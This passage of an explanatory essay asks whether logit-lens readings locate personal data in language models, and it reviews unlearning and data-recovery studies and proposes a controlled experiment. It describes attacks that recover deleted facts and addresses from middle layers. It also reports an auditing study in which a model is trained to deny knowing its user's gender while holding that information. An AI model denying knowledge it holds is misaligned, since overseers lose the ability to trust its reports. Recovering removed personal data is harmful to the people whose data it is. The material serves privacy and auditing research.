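The formula includes everything added through layer l, so it measures progress towards the final state rather than layer l's own contribution. Suppose three layers add (2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), giving a final state of (4, 0). The weights are then in the ratio 0.5 to 0.5 to 1, so layer 2 gets as large a share of the edit as layer 1 even though it added nothing. This may be a reasonable way to spread an edit, but the weights don't show where the data is.

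The method stopped almost all the leaks in these tests. When the researchers prompted GPT-J with the 200 tokens that came before each email address in its training data, the model gave 537 correct addresses before the edit and none afterwards. In a larger test that also covered phone numbers and web addresses, total leaks from such prompts fell from 2,655 to 5. MEMIT, a descendant of ROME, reduced them to 20. Scores on general language tests barely changed.

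Prompts that gave the person's name but no training text produced only 114 leaks before the edit. Ruzzetti and colleagues take such differences as a sign that models tend to memorise personal data as part of a passage instead of associating it with an individual. If they are right, the model may have memorised only a page that contains a phone number, and there may be no memory of the person to locate.

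### Recovering the data after removal

Ruzzetti and colleagues checked for leaks only by prompting the edited model, and they leave repeated attempts and more complex decoding to future work. Hughes and colleagues also relied on model-generated text, but someone who has a model's weights can do more than prompt it and read its output.

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether the logit lens could recover deleted facts. They deleted single facts from GPT-J with methods such as ROME, applied the lens to the middle layers, and collected up to 20 candidate answers. The deleted answer was among them 38 per cent of the time. Rephrasing the question, without looking inside the model, recovered it 29 per cent of the time.

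These were general facts, with answers such as "Spain", and a list of 20 plausible countries would sometimes contain the right one by luck. Still, the attack shows that the lens is useful for finding answers that remain readable in a model's middle layers after the model has stopped giving them, which tests of the output alone would miss. Patil and colleagues then changed the edit to also suppress the answer in the middle layers, which cut the lens attack's success rate to 2.4 per cent. However, their defences worked less well against attacks they were not designed for.

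None of these studies could check whether the removal had changed the right weights, because nobody knew which weights those were. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this in *LACUNA* by choosing the weights in advance. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mix of ordinary text and data about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights, which came from all but the last two layers. When the model trained on a person's data, only the weights assigned to that person's group could change.

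The researchers then tried to remove the data of three groups and keep that of the others. They tested three existing methods and an "oracle" that was given the list of the right weights. They scored each method by how well its changes to the weights picked out the right ones. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every right weight ranked above all the others.

For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while the oracle scored 0.915. SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. On ordinary tests of the model's output, SimNPO removed the addresses nearly as well as the oracle. So the fact that a model has stopped giving someone's address doesn't show that the engineers found where the address was stored.

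Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the removed addresses. They trained each model briefly on questions about other people and then prompted it 200 times. Many of the addresses returned in models edited with AlphaEdit, another descendant of ROME, and with MemFlex, which changes only the modules it identifies as relevant. Fewer returned with SimNPO, and the fewest with the oracle.

This suggests that changing the right weights makes removal last longer, but the evidence is not conclusive. The oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods, so its advantage may not come entirely from changing the right weights. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did. In the larger model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers, which the researchers could not explain.

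### Reading a user's attributes from activations

A model may also hold information about its user that never appears in its output. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) includes a test called User Gender, in which researchers trained a model to hold information about its user's gender without revealing it. When a user asks "Just between us, what's my gender?", the model trained for a female user generates a reply denying that it has this information. An auditor then tries to find the user's gender with tools that include the logit lens.

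The researchers reason that a model must represent a secret to use it, so the secret should be recoverable from the middle layers. That is plausible, although a particular lens may still fail to decode it. The auditor gets one guess between two options and would be right half the time by chance, so one correct reading is weak evidence.

In this test, the user's question doesn't reveal the answer, so the model must have learned it in training. If the lens ranks "woman" above "man" at some layer, the auditor learns that the information has reached that layer, but not which weights supplied it.

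A real assistant could also get the answer from the conversation. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which describes an automated way of auditing models, selects sparse-autoencoder features that might reveal a user's gender. Its instructions are to find features related to pronouns, names, titles and the ways people refer to themselves. Such features would activate when a user writes "as a mother of two", even if the assistant has stored nothing about her.

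A probe trained to predict a user's gender, age or health has the same problem, because it may learn features that are only correlated with the attribute. Bhalla and colleagues suspected this of their probes. To show that a probe is reading a stored memory, a researcher would have to give the model the same message with and without that memory and see whether the prediction changes.

### What a reading implies in each case

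Suppose a lens shows Dr Okafor's name at layer 20 of a 32-layer model. What this says about storage depends on how the assistant remembers the name:

| Where the name is | How to find its location | What the reading adds |
|---|---|---|
| A note in the prompt | Read the prompt | The name has reached layer 20 in this run |
| An adapter | Open the user's adapter file | Changes up to layer 20 were enough to make the name readable |
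| A memory table | Calculate the row addresses | The lookup has probably worked |
| Pretrained weights | No established method | Weights up to layer 20 were enough to make the name readable |

When a note supplies the personal memory, the layer reading shows retrieval, not storage. Deleting the note and running the same question again tests this. If the name disappears from the readings, it came from the note.

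An adapter spreads its changes over many layers, and the name may become readable only near the end. If the name first appears at layer 28, changes in layers 5 to 27 could still be mostly responsible for it, so an engineer who concludes that the adapter stores the name at layer 28 could be wrong.

The adapter file gives the engineer a much better test than a lens does. It lists every change to the weights, so the engineer can switch the changes off in one layer at a time, or on in only one layer, and check whether the model still gives the name. The results may be hard to interpret if several layers can compensate for one another, but unlike a lens reading, they concern the weights that hold the memory.

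For a memory table, the hash functions determine the exact rows before the model runs. Using the original Engram code, Li estimates that 30 facts about one user would occupy 0.027 per cent of the table. Searching for these rows with a lens would be pointless and could mislead, because the most effective rows are not the ones that look most like the answer.

A reading would be useful for finding where the memory is stored only in the last case, which is also the only case where nobody can check the result. Researchers could compare the lens with another method, such as Wu and colleagues' neuron scores, but Boglioni and colleagues point out that this is circular. If two methods agree, they may both be right, or they may both identify the layers where the model prepares its output instead.

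### Long names, rare strings and unspoken facts

Personal facts are harder to read with a lens than facts about the Eiffel Tower because lenses score single tokens, and many surnames take several. If a tokenizer splits "Okafor" into "Ok" and "afor", a high score for "Ok" could mean that the model is about to write the surname or just the word "Ok". The token "afor" becomes likely only after the model has written "Ok", and by then the input already contains part of the answer.

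The logit lens is even less reliable for phone numbers. If each digit is a token, the lens has a one in ten chance of ranking the right digit above the other nine by luck, and a list of the top ten tokens may well contain all ten digits. A researcher would have to score the whole number against many alternatives, as Wu and colleagues did with the exposure metric. But exposure is computed from the model's output, and there is no standard equivalent for a middle layer.

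Other details are easy to guess. An email address often consists of a person's name and an employer's domain, so a model could produce it without having memorised it. For this reason, Boglioni and colleagues chose four types of data that range from email addresses, which are fairly predictable, to driver's licence numbers, which are not. A useful control is to ask the model about invented people with similar names. If the lens shows equally convincing addresses for them, it is showing the model's guesses rather than memorised addresses.

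Some facts affect what a model writes without appearing in it. An assistant that knows about a woman's heart condition might suggest low-salt recipes without mentioning it. Tests of the output would find no leak, so lenses are most useful in such cases. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The logit lens often gave the word a high probability in the middle to late layers. To guess the word, the researchers averaged the probabilities at layer 32 and left out every token that the model had written.

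Layer 32 was chosen because the secret words, which were common ones such as "smile", often appeared there. An auditor looking for something personal would not know which layer to read or which word to expect, and a diagnosis may have no token of its own. Even a clear reading of "smile" at layer 32 would not show which weights stored it, since the whole model went through the training that taught it the secret.

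### Using readings to narrow the search

A defender of layer readings could accept all of this and reply that researchers can combine readings with interventions. If a name is absent from the prompt and the logit lens shows it at layer 20, the weights up to layer 20 and the unembedding matrix were sufficient to produce that reading. Researchers can then narrow the search within those layers. For example, they can patch in states from a run about a different person, or ablate groups of layers, and check each time whether the model still gives the name.

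This is a good argument, and each half of it has some support. Patil and colleagues' attack shows that a lens can find information that doesn't appear in the output, and Hochman and colleagues' experiments show that interventions can identify short sequences of layers that are enough for a fact. But the reading sets only an upper limit on where one copy of the information is stored, and other copies may be stored above layer 20. A name that the lens can't read at layer 10 may still be there in another form, and an intervention at layer 10 that stops recall may have damaged the model's recognition of the person rather than its memory of them.

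The LACUNA models can't settle the question, because each group's weights are scattered at random over almost every layer. Chang and colleagues' earlier benchmark, which taught a model certain texts by training only chosen neurons, doesn't settle it either, since it used some neurons in every layer. A suitable experiment would confine the memories to different depths:

1. Invent several hundred people and divide them at random into four groups. Train the first group's data only into layers 1 to 8 of a 32-layer model, the second group's into layers 9 to 16, and so on. Repeat the training with the groups exchanged, in case some people's data is easier to read.
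2. Give the model to researchers who don't know the assignment. They must not have the earlier version of the model, because subtracting its weights would reveal where the training took place.
3. Have one team guess the layers for each person from lens readings, a second team from interventions, and a third from both. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.
4. Remove each person's data by changing only the layers that a team chose. Use the same removal method on the correct layers and on random ones for comparison.
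5. Try to recover the data with reworded questions, with a lens, and with further training on other people's data.

If the third team did clearly better than the second, the readings would be helping to find the memory. If its removals also withstood the recovery attempts nearly as well as removals from the correct layers, the method would be useful for deleting a real person's data. But if the names became readable at about the same layer for all four groups, or for all but the group trained into the top layers, the lens would be showing when the model prepares a name for output, regardless of where the name was stored.

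Even a success might not carry over to ordinary models. Training that confines a person's data to eight layers may produce a more localised memory than pretraining does, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not always be very localised. They suggest that developers who have to train on sensitive data may do better to confine it to chosen weights from the start.
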